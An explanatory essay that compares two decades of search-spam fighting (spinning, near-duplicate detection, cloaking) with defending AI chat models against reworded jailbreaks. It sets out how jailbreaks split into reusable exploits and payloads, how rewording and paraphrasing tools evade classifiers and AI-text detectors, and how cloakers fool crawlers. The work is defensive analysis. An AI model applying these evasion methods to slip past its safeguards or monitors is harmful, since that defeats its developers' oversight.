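# What the history of search spam predicts about defending AI models against reworded jailbreaks

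## Search spam, jailbreaks and the outcomes being compared

Search spam consists of web pages and links made to gain more search traffic than the pages' value to readers would earn. Search engines have fought it since the 1990s. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and developers have fought jailbreaks since they first opened chat models to the public. In both cases, an automatic system judges text from strangers, some of whom profit from its mistakes, and often the easiest way to cause a mistake is to change how a text looks while keeping its substance. The record for search spam is some twenty years longer, so it may help predict how jailbreak defence will turn out. Successful attacks may die out, both sides may keep spending more and more, or attackers may keep succeeding at a rate that developers tolerate.

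### How search engines rank pages

Google's guide to its search engine describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers download pages, mostly by following links from known pages. The indexing stage then analyses the text and images, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group. When a user types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors. Google does not accept payment to rank pages higher.

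Most of the early factors measured either relevance or importance. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), an early survey of spamming methods by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, is organised around these two terms. Relevance is how well a page's text matches the query. The classic measure, TFIDF, multiplies two numbers for each query word. The first, term frequency, is the word's share of the page. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its term frequency is 0.2. The second, inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. If 4 of the 40 documents in a collection contain "apple", it is 40/4, or 10. (Many versions take a logarithm at this step.) The page then scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "apple". A spammer who adds six more copies of the word raises the term frequency to 12/36 and the score to about 3.3 without making the page more useful to readers.

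Importance is a page's general standing, whatever the query. Google's first measure of it was PageRank, which Google lists among the core systems it launched with. A page ranks as important if other important pages link to it, so score flows along links. For any group of pages the total is

PR(group) = PR(static) + PR(in) − PR(out) − PR(sink).

The static part is the small score that every page gets for existing. The other terms are the score gained through links from outside, the score lost through links to outside, and the score lost through pages that link nowhere. A spammer can use the formula to raise one page's score by owning many pages, getting links from other people's sites, linking to nobody outside the group, leaving no pages without links, and pointing every other page at the one that should rise. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call such a group of pages a spam farm.

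A high rank is worth money because clicks are concentrated at the top of the list. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine against Google, reports that on desktop the ten unpaid results on the first page drew about 95% of all clicks on unpaid results. The top result alone drew about 35%, and the first result on page two drew about 1%. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, so the top result can't be getting its clicks only because it is the best one. These figures are old, and Google now puts AI-written answers on many results pages, so the percentages have probably changed.

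### The main kinds of search spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* defines it as imitating the signals of quality without having the quality. Both definitions depend on a page's true value, which no search engine can measure. Search engines instead measure things that usually go along with value, and spammers can produce many of those things directly. The keywords meta tag, for example, let authors list a page's topics in an invisible field, and spammers filled it with whatever people were searching for. By 2005 search engines gave the field little weight or ignored it, so honest authors lost the use of it too.

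Keyword stuffing repeats search terms on a page to make the page seem more relevant to a search engine. Some spammers put whole dictionaries on a page to catch rare queries, which had little competition. Others inserted their terms into copied news articles, partly so that filters for plain repetition would miss them.

Link schemes make a page seem more important than it is. Spammers buy links, trade them, post them in blog comments, or take over expired domains that other sites still link to. A subtler method is the honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software documentation. Honest people link to these pages, and hidden links on them pass the importance on to the spam pages.

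Content spinning automatically rewords one article into many versions so that duplicate detectors do not match them. It mostly serves link schemes, since each version can carry a link to the site the spammer is promoting. It is also cheap. For *DSpin* (2014), Zhang, Wang and Voelker bought a leading spinning program for $77.

A doorway page is a page that a spammer builds, or hacks into someone else's site, to rank in search and send its visitors to another site. One example in Google's current spam policies is a set of pages, each aimed at a different city, that all send visitors to one place. Cloaking means serving a search engine's crawler different content from what human visitors get. The spammer's server recognises the crawler by its network address or the name it announces, and might send it a page about travel while showing people a page selling discount drugs. Cloaking doesn't raise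 a page's rank by itself, but it hides the keyword stuffing and links that do.

Google usually penalizes spam by ranking it lower or removing it from the results. Automated systems impose most penalties, and human reviewers can add what Google calls a manual action.

### Spam methods and search engine responses, 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Cloaking is standard practice among firms that sell search rankings, according to a trade journalist whom Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) quote in *Cloak and Dagger*.
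- January 2005: Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announces that links with a "nofollow" label will earn no ranking credit, which removes the reward for spam comments on blogs.
- 2005: Spam farms, too expensive a few years earlier, have become common because domains and hosting now cost much less, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report.
- February 2011: Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) introduces the Panda update, which demotes sites that copy others or add little, and noticeably changes 11.8% of queries.
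- April 2012: Google (2012) announces the Penguin update against keyword stuffing, link schemes and spun text, which visibly changes about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones.
- By 2014: Spammers have responded by making copied text harder to recognise, and automatic spinning is popular, Zhang and colleagues observe.
- November 2021 to October 2023: Google's public status dashboard lists four spam updates, one of them against link spam.
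- March 2024: Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) adds policies against exploiting expired domains, mass-producing pages, and placing outside content on a trusted site to borrow its rank.
- August 2025: Google starts its only spam update of the year, which takes more than 26 days to roll out.
- April 2026: Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) bans sites that stop the browser's back button from returning a visitor to the previous page.
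- May 2026: Google clarifies that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Search, without adding rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).
- October 2026: Google finishes its fourth spam update of the year after nearly two weeks, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*.

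Over these years, some of Google's rules have shifted from how a page was made to what it is for. An older policy targeted automatically generated content. The 2024 policy covers pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, whether by machines, people or both, because Google said it isn't always clear any more which of these was involved. Rewording a page doesn't exempt it from such a rule, but someone still has to detect the page's purpose, and that depends on signals. Google declined to name the signals behind its 2012 update because it didn't want to give people a way to game the results.

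The timeline is a poor guide to whether Google or the spammers are winning. One update changed 11.8% of queries, but that figure measures how much Google intervened, not how much spam survived. Google released four spam updates in 2026 and one in 2025, which could reflect more spam, faster tools (the March 2026 update took under twenty hours) or just a different release schedule.

### How developers protect a chat model

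The first protection is refusal training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate answers and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) argue in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that, as a result, a deployed model's refusals often lag months behind the newest attacks.

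Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that they can update much more often. An input classifier checks what the user sends and can block a request before the main model processes it. An output classifier checks the main model's reply. This helps against rewording, because a disguised request that works usually has to produce an answer the attacker can use, and the classifier can look for harm in that answer. But Piet and colleagues note that detectors that read responses tend to flag objectionable replies that no jailbreak produced.

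Account enforcement acts on the person instead of the text. A developer who sees repeated attempts from one account can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. A ban doesn't fix the weakness the user found, but it makes the next attempt take more effort, at least where new accounts are hard to get.

### What a jailbreak is made of

Piet and colleagues split a jailbreak into an exploit and a payload. The payload is the harmful question or instruction. The exploit is the text around it that gets the model to comply, for instance by setting up a role-play. An exploit that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak, which people can reuse and share. From early 2023 to 2024, users of a website called JailbreakChat uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues believe, though they did not measure it, that most jailbreaks in circulation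 have been universal, since an exploit for a single payload takes effort and can't be shared for other uses. That seems plausible for 2023, the year their data come from.

Surface-form rewriting means changing the wording, style, language or format of a text while keeping what it asks for or says. Examples include paraphrase, translation, encoding and a shift into verse or fiction. A competent reader who compares the two versions should agree that they ask for the same thing. Splitting a task into several questions, each harmless alone, therefore doesn't count, because the individual questions ask for something else. Attacks that use character strings found by an optimisation program, which mean nothing to a human reader, are also a different kind. Google similarly lists synonym swaps and translation among the ways people disguise content scraped from other web pages.

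An invariant is anything that rewriting leaves unchanged, and a detector that relies on one keeps working when the words change. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described one in 2005. Reputable pages seldom link to spam, so a search engine can use link patterns to separate the two without recognising each spamming technique. For a jailbreak, the obvious candidates are the meaning of the payload and the content of the answer. Both are harder to extract from a text than a list of links.

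The parts of the two contests pair up as follows.

| Part | Search | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Spammer, who wants visitors | Jailbreaker, who wants an answer the model should refuse |
| Inspector | Crawler, which fetches pages for the ranking system | Classifier, which reads the request or the reply |
| Check against known material | Duplicate detector | Pattern filter, which looks for phrases from known jailbreaks |
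| Sanction | Lower rank or removal from results | Refusal, or a ban on the account |

Of the pairs compared here, the crawler and the input classifier are the least alike. A crawler has to request the page from the spammer's own server, which can send it a different page from the one visitors see. An input classifier reads the same message the model receives, so a jailbreaker has to write one text that looks harmless to the classifier and still gets the request across to the model.

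### Measuring who is winning

Four quantities are enough to tell the possible outcomes apart, provided someone measures all of them over the same period.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that get what the attacker wanted, which is a harmful answer from a model or, in search, a spam page among the results people see. The rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The rate also depends on whether the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed them with knowledge of the particular defence or with feedback from it. A defence that stops every jailbreak on an old list can still fail against an attacker who is probing it.

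The cost of a new working attack is the money or time an attacker must spend to find another after the defender has blocked the last one. The exposure window is the time between the first use of a working attack and the moment the defence blocks it. In 2011 Wang and colleagues found that cloaked pages were likely to stay in popular search engines' results for several days. An attacker has to recover the cost within the exposure window. For example, a spam campaign that costs $500 to set up and earns $100 a day makes a profit if it survives for more than five days, but loses money if the search engine removes it after three. The defender can make the campaign unprofitable by raising its setup cost or by removing it sooner.

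Defenses can also block honest users' harmless requests. A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A developer can always lower the false negative rate by accepting more false positives, and a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore fix one rate and report the other. Piet and colleagues found that an existing detector, PromptGuard, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks when its false positive rate was set at 1%.

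If a service received a million messages and one in a thousand was a jailbreak, a detector with those error rates would catch 869 jailbreaks and flag 9,990 innocent messages. More than nine in ten flags would fall on honest users, even though the detector flags only one percent of innocent messages. In search, the equivalent error is a legitimate site losing its rank. Google lets site owners ask it to reconsider a manual action, and within the European Economic Area it no longer applies manual actions under its policy on borrowed site reputation.

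Jailbreak defence converges if the success rate of adaptive attacks falls towards zero and stays there without a rise in false positives. Along the way, new working attacks should become steadily more expensive and exposure windows should shorten. It escalates if attackers spend more on each new attack and developers spend more on each block, while the success rate and the exposure window keep returning to roughly their earlier levels. It stabilises if the success rate levels off above zero and the costs, exposure windows and false positives level off too. The developer has then in effect decided that tolerating the remaining attacks costs less than stopping them.

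Measurements have to cover several rounds of attack and response. Attackers' success rate tends to drop just after a defender updates and to recover as attackers adjust, so results from the week after a patch can look like convergence whatever the longer trend is. The measurements also have to include each side's spending, because the success rate can be flat under either escalation or stabilisation, and only spending distinguishes the two.

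## Reworded articles and the detectors that caught them

Search engines try to list each article once, so a spammer who posts one article on hundreds of sites needs the copies to look different. A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each page's text and looking for equal codes. But changing a single character changes the hash, and many legitimate copies differ in a date, an advertisement or a visitor counter. Engineers therefore developed methods for finding pages that are nearly the same, and the makers of spinning tools designed them to evade those methods.

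### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues described what became the classic method and tested it on 30 million pages from AltaVista, an early search engine. Their program treats a page as a sequence of words, ignoring formatting and capital letters, and lists every run of w consecutive words, called a shingle. With w = 4, the words "a rose is a rose is a rose" contain five runs but only three different shingles: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is".

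The program compares two pages by their Jaccard similarity, which Broder and colleagues call resemblance:

J(A, B) = (shingles that A and B share) / (different shingles in A and B together).

Identical pages score 1, and pages with no shingles in common score 0. If two pages have 100 shingles each and share 50, they have 150 distinct shingles in total, so they score 50/150, or about 0.33.

Comparing every pair among 30 million pages would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons, so the program keeps only a small sample of each page's shingles. It turns every shingle into a number, using the same scrambling function for all pages, and keeps the smallest numbers. Identical pages therefore get identical samples, which they wouldn't if the program sampled each page at random. Among all the shingles on two pages, each is equally likely to get the smallest number, so the chance that the pages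 share the shingle with the smallest number is exactly their Jaccard similarity. Later versions use 84 different functions and count how often two pages have the same smallest number.

Broder's group wanted to find mirrored copies and pages that had moved to a new address. They mentioned detecting plagiarism as another use, but warned that the method offered limited security because it always sampled the same way.

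### Simhash

Simhash, a method by the computer scientist Moses Charikar, reduces a whole page to a 64-bit fingerprint, which takes up less storage than shingle samples. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested it on 8 billion pages at Google. The calculation has four steps.

1. Split the page into features, mostly words, and give each one a weight.
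2. Hash each feature into 64 bits.
3. Keep 64 running totals that start at zero. For each feature, add its weight to a total if the matching bit of its hash is 1, and subtract it if the bit is 0.
4. Set each bit of the fingerprint to 1 if its total is positive and to 0 if it isn't.

A four-bit version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a page has the words "camera" (weight 3, hash 1011), "cheap" (weight 1, hash 0110) and "lens" (weight 1, hash 1100). The totals are 3, −1, 3 and 1, so the fingerprint is 1011. If a spammer replaces "cheap" with "budget" (weight 1, hash 1001), the totals become 5, −3, 1 and 3, and the fingerprint is still 1011. An ordinary hash of the page would have changed completely.

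Manku and colleagues counted two pages as near-duplicates if their 64-bit fingerprints differed in at most 3 bits. At that limit, about three-quarters of the pairs they flagged were real near-duplicates, and they found about three-quarters of the near-duplicates in their sample. To find such pairs quickly, a program can split each fingerprint into four blocks of 16 bits. Three differing bits can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and the program can look that block up in a sorted table.

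Neither method was meant for reworded text. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared shingling with a version of Charikar's method on 1.6 billion pages. A pair counted as correct only if the differences were trivial, such as a timestamp, a session number or part of the web address. Even on this easy task, only 38% of the pairs found by shingling were correct, compared with 50% for Charikar's method. Most of the errors were pairs from the same site, such as two shop pages with the same template but different products. When the pages were on different sites, 86% of the pairs found by shingling were correct.

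### Why spinning tools changed one word in four

Suppose a spinning tool replaces each word of an article with probability 0.25, independently of the others. A four-word shingle stays intact only if all four words do, so its probability of staying intact is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the original and the spun version each have N shingles, they share 0.32N and have 2N − 0.32N = 1.68N distinct shingles in total. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.32/1.68, or about 0.19, although three-quarters of the words are the same.

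Two spun versions of one original are even less alike. If we ignore the chance that the tool picked the same synonym twice, a word matches only if the tool left it unchanged both times, which has probability 0.56. About 10% of the shingles then match, and the similarity is about 0.05. A search engine that has never seen the original can only compare the spun versions with each other.

Shorter shingles survive better:

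| Words per shingle | Shingles that survive | Jaccard similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.13 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.05 |

Unrelated pages can share short shingles. The makers of The Best Spinner, the program that Zhang and colleagues bought for their study of spinning, therefore advised users to change at least one word in every four. According to their manual, duplicate detectors such as the plagiarism checker Copyscape used shingles of at least four words because shorter ones gave too many false positives. A tool that changed exactly every fourth word would leave no four-word run intact, so the similarity would be zero. Real tools are less regular, since they also swap whole phrases and can't find a synonym for every word.

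Simhash ignores word order, so it doesn't have this weakness, but its three-bit limit is far too strict to catch spun text. On average, the share of bits that differ is roughly the angle between the two pages' word vectors divided by 180 degrees. If all words have equal weight and a quarter of them change, the angle is about 41 degrees and about 15 of the 64 bits differ. The three-bit limit allows only about one word in a hundred to change. A search engine could raise the limit, but it would then match more of the shop pages and templates that caused most of the errors in Henzinger's test.

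### DSpin and the words a spinner never changes

Sequences of words are a poor invariant for a detector because a spinner can easily break them. Zhang and colleagues found a better one by reverse-engineering the spinner.

The Best Spinner took its replacements from a synonym dictionary and downloaded the latest version, encrypted, each time it started. The researchers worked out from the program's code how to fetch and decrypt the file, which in August 2013 held 750,114 synonyms in 92,386 entries. The tool could replace a word only if the dictionary listed it, so the researchers could tell which words it would never change. To compare two pages, their detector, DSpin, sorts the words of each into mutables, which are in the dictionary, and immutables, which aren't. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of immutables. Immutables made up only about 6% of a typical page, which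 made the comparison fast.

To test the idea, researchers spun a 482-word article about mobile advertising five times under each of 16 combinations of settings and compared the results with unrelated articles from the same directory.

| What the detector compared | Spun from the same article | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word shingles | 21 to 61% | 20% |
| Sentences reduced to parts of speech | 21 to 39% | 20% |
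| Immutables | 75 to 98% | 28% |
| Mutables, counting synonyms as matches | 77 to 93% | 59% |

Only the immutables separated the two groups by a wide margin. They scored between 87 and 98% at the settings the manual recommended, and scored lowest at the most aggressive setting, which replaced every word it could. Comparing parts of speech failed because the tool often replaced a word with a phrase or with a different part of speech.

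At the one-word-in-four setting, spun articles scored 41 to 61% on shingles, well above the calculated 19%. This is partly because the tool left 78 to 84% of the words unchanged, not the 75% the setting implies. The 20% score for unrelated articles is also odd, since articles by different people usually share very few four-word runs. The pages probably had some standard text in common. If a third of every page were standard text, unrelated pages would score 20%, and spun ones would score about 45% after also accounting for how few words the tool changed. The researchers don't discuss this, so it's only a guess, but it would mean that shingles do even worse on the articles themselves than the table suggests.

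Because DSpin relies on so few words, a few foreign words or symbols can make two unrelated pages match. It therefore runs a second check on each matching pair, comparing the mutables after looking up their synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms. This check is slow, but DSpin runs it only on pairs that have already matched.

In a larger test, the researchers spun 30 articles 20 times each, and DSpin matched all 600 results to their sources. But they used the same dictionary for spinning and detecting, so the test provides little evidence about other tools.

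The researchers then tried DSpin on real spam. They paid a freelancer to post links, and the resulting list of pages led them to 797 wikis that spammers were using. They crawled these wikis daily in December 2012 and kept 632,966 pages, after removing those that were very short, full of links or not in English. Of these, 205,085 (32%) were exact duplicates, so many spammers hadn't reworded anything. DSpin identified another 225,070 (36%) as spun, just over half of the remaining pages. In a commercial article directory that banned spun content, it identified 7% as spun. The wikis were chosen because spammers had already found them, so the wiki figure would be far too high as an estimate for the whole web.

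To look for false positives, the researchers sampled 99 groups of matching pages from the wikis and 99 from the directory, and read two pages from each group. The pages in all 198 pairs were related, although many were near-copies with a new title or footer. Even with no errors in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The check also can't show how much spun text DSpin missed, because the researchers read only pages that it had flagged.

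Zhang and colleagues expected spammers to respond and discussed how they might. A spinning company could change its dictionary often, though 94% of the words had stayed the same over 138 days. Frequent changes would probably mean a smaller dictionary and worse text, but the researchers conceded that worse text might still be good enough for link spam, which hardly anyone reads. The company could also keep the dictionary on its own servers and spin articles there. This would cost it more, and the researchers argued that a defender could still reconstruct the dictionary by submitting articles and seeing which words came back unchanged.

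That reply works for any tool that draws on a fixed list of synonyms, but it is less convincing for human rewriters. DSpin caught some articles that read so smoothly that a person had probably edited them, but the researchers thought it had caught these by luck. They had not tested DSpin on articles spun by people or by any other program.

### Detectors that looked for traces of mass production

DSpin needs two versions of an article to compare, while some earlier detectors could judge a page or site by signs that a machine had produced it.

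Researchers at Microsoft came across the problem by accident while measuring how often web pages change. They noticed that German pages were about nine times as likely as others to change completely from week to week. The cause was a single spammer, who had over a million addresses on 116,654 host names, all served from one network address. The spammer's program built a new page for every visit by combining grammatical German sentences at random. The researchers admitted that they had been lucky, because they wouldn't have noticed the program if it had produced the same page for every request to the same address.

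*Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) described a method that doesn't need such luck. It removes near-duplicate pages, samples 84 five-word phrases from each remaining page, and counts how many are popular, meaning that they also occur in at least four other pages. Most of the German spammer's pages had 50 to 80 popular phrases. For any suspicious page, the method can also search for a covering set, a small group of other pages that together contain all of that page's popular phrases.

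Stitching combines existing sentences into a new page without changing them. Spinning the sentences first would break up most of the five-word phrases, and the 2005 study didn't test that combination.

The method also picks out honest sites. When Fetterly and colleagues ranked sites with many repeated phrases by their number of pages, the German spammer came first and a weather site came second, because forecasts reuse the same few phrases. Several large reference and shopping sites followed. The researchers had to inspect sites by hand to separate spam from legitimate reuse. On roughly a third of the pages they studied, at least half of the sampled phrases also appeared elsewhere, even after they removed near-duplicates.

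Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, used statistics of the text itself. They took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine, labelled each one by hand, and found that 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. Then they looked for measurements that differed between spam and other pages:

- Titles of 24 words or more belonged to spam more often than not, though only 1.2% of pages had them.
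- Every page whose words averaged ten letters was spam. Spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to catch people who forgot the space.
- Pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less when compressed were spam 70% of the time, because repeated text compresses well.
- Pages made of unusually common or unusually rare three-word sequences were more likely to be spam. The common ones suggest repetition, and the rare ones suggest words drawn at random.

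The best single measurement, compressibility, found only 27.9% of the spam and misjudged 12% of all pages. A decision tree, which sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no tests, did much better when it used all the measurements together. The final classifier combined the votes of ten such trees, each trained to focus on the pages that earlier trees had misjudged. It found 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2%, and wrongly flagged 199 legitimate pages, a false positive rate of 1.3%.

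Ntoulas and colleagues trained and tested their detector on pages from one crawl, so spammers had no chance to react. Its measurements mostly detect keyword stuffing, and many of them miss articles spun from real ones, which have a normal length, normal words and little repetition. Odd word sequences might still give a spun article away, since clumsy synonyms produce phrases that people rarely write.

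Shahid, Farooqi and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to spinning in *Accurate Detection of Automatically Spun Content via Stylometric Analysis*. They argued that spinning software leaves its own traces in writing style, which stylometry measures. Their detector recognised spun documents and matched them to their source articles without access to the dictionary, which had been DSpin's most awkward requirement. But they generated their test documents with one popular program, and another rewriter might leave different or fewer traces.

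### Rewriting by language models

A language model can rewrite every sentence of an article, reorder its points and still produce fluent text. It has no list of synonyms to extract, so any word may change, except perhaps names and figures that the rewriter wants to keep. This removes the set of unchanging words that DSpin relied on.

Most research on this kind of rewriting is about detectors of AI-written text. Unlike DSpin, which checks whether a text copies another, these detectors check whether a machine wrote it. The research still shows how well statistical detectors work when a language model does the rewording.

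The best-known early test is by Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on novels with more than one English translation, because two translations of a paragraph give the same content in different words. They paraphrased each machine-written text once and ran several detectors on the results, each set to a 1% false positive rate.

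DetectGPT, which checks whether small changes make a text less probable to a language model, caught 70.3% of the texts from GPT-2 XL before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. Detection of watermarked text, in which the model favours certain words that a detector then counts, fell less, from 100% to 57%. By an automatic measure, 94% of these paraphrases kept the original meaning. The paraphraser, DIPPER, made only one attempt per text and got no feedback from the detectors, so an attacker who kept trying would presumably have done better.

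Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that relies on meaning staying the same when the words change. The company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes, then checks a suspicious text by searching the store for a passage with a similar meaning. With 15 million stored passages, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, at a false positive rate of 1%.

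Other researchers had argued that detection must become no better than guessing as machine writing approaches the quality of human writing. That argument doesn't apply when a company searches its records of what its model wrote, because the search doesn't depend on a difference in quality. But the company has to keep every output, and the search can't catch text from a different model or from one run on a private computer.

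Detectors have improved since 2023, at least against DIPPER. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on text paraphrased once with DIPPER. All nine caught less of it than of the unaltered text, but most of the losses were modest. Binoculars, which did best on unaltered text, dropped from catching 74% to 68% at a 1% false positive rate. Shill and Nandi think the paraphraser adds its own recognisable style instead of removing the first model's.

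Synonym replacement, the old spinner's trick, did more damage. When Shill and Nandi used texts with about a fifth of the words replaced by synonyms, Binoculars caught only 30%. Binoculars and similar detectors rely on language models' tendency to pick probable words, and a synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces. Shill and Nandi report that detectors trained on labelled examples were barely affected, which is true of how well these detectors ranked machine text above human text overall. But at the fixed 1% rate, the share caught by one of them, RADAR, fell by a third, from 24% to 16%.

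Changes to characters are easier to undo than changes to words. Inserting invisible characters badly disrupted several detectors, and one detector flagged 98% of human writing containing them as machine-made. Deleting the invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly. Synonym swaps can't be reversed this way, because the altered text doesn't show what the original word was.

Search spammers typically reword articles that somebody else wrote, so the most relevant tests of detectors start from human writing. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, includes human texts that a language model has rewritten, alongside machine-written versions of the same material. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars and another leading detector caught 91 to 94% of the text that a model wrote directly but only 15 to 31% of the rewritten human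 text. A search engine that used these detectors would miss most articles spun by a language model, and it would also flag honest authors who had used a model to polish their own writing.

How well rewording hides AI text depends largely on whether the rewriter was built to evade detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small general-purpose model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, with every detector and on both datasets. A second, heavier round moved the scores towards the uncertain middle. Humanizers, commercial tools sold specifically to get past detectors, do far better. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two leading commercial detectors missed more than 96% of a set of AI-rewritten abstracts after a humanizer had processed them. Shill and Nandi also cite a paraphraser that other researchers trained by trial and error against detectors,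 which then caught an average of 0.1% of its output.

*IdeaLens* (2026), a recent detector, tries to ignore wording by extracting the ideas from a long text and judging whether they are typical of AI. It wrongly flagged one of 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Tricks with characters don't affect it, but paraphrasing still lowers its detection rate more than any other attack in the tests. Paraphrasing should leave a text's ideas intact, so the weak point may be the program that extracts them.

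### Which rewriters the search detectors beat

Published tests have shown since 2014 that search spam detection can withstand rewriting, but only by software that swaps words from a fixed dictionary. The success of Zhang and colleagues in 2014 owed a lot to the fact that many spammers used the same product, which stored its dictionary on their computers and changed it slowly. Taking apart that one program therefore exposed a large share of all spun text. By 2017 defenders could detect spun text without the dictionary. Neither the 2014 study nor the 2017 study included an adaptive attack.

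The search by meaning that Krishna and colleagues tested is the closest thing to a robust method against language models. A search engine is in some ways better placed to use it than an AI company, because it already holds a copy of much of the public web, where spammers find their articles. Zhang and colleagues found 229 groups of spun pages that included both wiki spam and an article from the commercial directory. In the groups with a single directory article, 92% of the wiki pages appeared after it, often by weeks or months. A crawler would usually have had time to store the source before the reworded copies appeared.

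A search by meaning would also find close matches among legitimate pages, such as ten newspapers reporting one event or ten shops describing one camera. The 1% false positive rate in the 2023 test came from human texts that had no particular reason to resemble the stored ones, so the rate would probably be higher on the web.

Google's 2024 policy against scaled content abuse, its term for mass-produced pages, is based on the purpose and number of the pages. Rewording changes neither, so Google can apply the policy without recognising reworded text. A spammer who needs links from a thousand pages still has to publish a thousand pages, however original each one looks.

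The weather site in the 2005 ranking shows that numbers alone can't identify spam, so Google also needs evidence of purpose, and links can provide some. Nearly all the spun wiki pages that Zhang and colleagues found linked to sites the spammers were promoting. In groups of fewer than 100 pages, the spammers often varied the destination, and there were about 56 different linked domains for every 100 pages. In larger groups there were only about 16. A big campaign has to link to a limited number of sites, and rewriting the articles doesn't hide that.

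## Cloaking, or showing the inspector a different page

The checks on reworded articles all assume that the search engine has the page visitors will see, and cloaking makes that assumption false. Wang and colleagues describe a typical case from May 2011, when they searched Google for a celebrity's Twitter account. Google's stored copy of the eighth result contained text and pictures about her, but clicking the link on a Windows computer led to a fraudulent antivirus offer. When the researchers visited again from their own network, identifying themselves as Google's crawler, they got the site's harmless home page. The server could evidently distinguish the real crawler from both ordinary visitors and anyone else using the crawler's name.

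### How a server recognises a crawler

Spammers have relied on four main signals, roughly in this order: the name a visitor gives, its network address, the page it came from, and whether it can run the code in a page.

Every request for a web page includes a field called User-Agent that names the visitor's software. Google's crawler uses the name Googlebot, so a server can look for that word, or for general ones such as "spider", and send a different page when it finds one. The search engine can respond by fetching the page again under an ordinary browser's name and comparing the copies. Search engines still do this, although it roughly doubles the number of downloads. In February 2026, when some marketers were discussing separate pages for AI crawlers, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing asked whether they really wanted to double the crawl load, since "We'll crawl anyway to check similarity"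 (PPC Land, 2026).

A crawler can give any name, but its network address is harder to disguise because the server needs a real address to reply to. Spammers therefore keep lists of search engines' addresses. They can also do a reverse lookup, which finds the name registered for an address. For Google's crawler, that name ends in googlebot.com.

Google taught site owners this method because some spammers' programs claimed to be Googlebot and honest sites wanted to block them. *How to verify Googlebot* (Cutts, 2006) recommended a reverse lookup of the visitor's address, then an ordinary lookup of the resulting name, which should lead back to the same address. An impostor can register a false name for its own address but can't make Google's records point to that address. Unfortunately, the test works just as well for cloakers who want to recognise the real Googlebot.

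To get around address checks, a search engine has to visit from addresses that spammers don't associate with it. It also needs a steady supply of new ones, because a spammer can show the scam page to unknown visitors, note which visits came just before the page vanished from the results, and add those addresses to the list of ones the search engine uses. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) used prepaid phone plans and their own home connections for the research in *Cloak of Visibility*, but a search engine checking billions of pages would need far more.

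When someone clicks a link, the browser usually sends the new site the address of the page the link was on. A server that checks this address can show the scam only to people arriving from a search engine. This also hides the scam from the owner of a hacked site, who normally visits directly. An inspector can get past the check by pretending to click through from a results page, which takes little more than an extra visit. The browser used to pass on the search terms too, so a server could show the scam only to people who had searched for particular terms, such as the name of a drug. That check became much less useful once Google encrypted searches and stopped passing on the terms.

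The fourth signal depends on JavaScript, code that runs in the browser and can add text to a page or send the visitor elsewhere. If a crawler doesn't run the code, a spammer can send everyone the same file and still show visitors something different. Google used to read only the raw text. In *Understanding web pages better* (2014), Google announced that its indexing system had started running the code, or rendering, on a substantial number of pages. It said that this was hard to do at the scale of the web and that some code was too complex to run. In May 2019, Google moved its crawler to the current version of Chrome's rendering engine, which supported more than 1,000 features that the old one lacked, and promised regular updates (Google, 2019).

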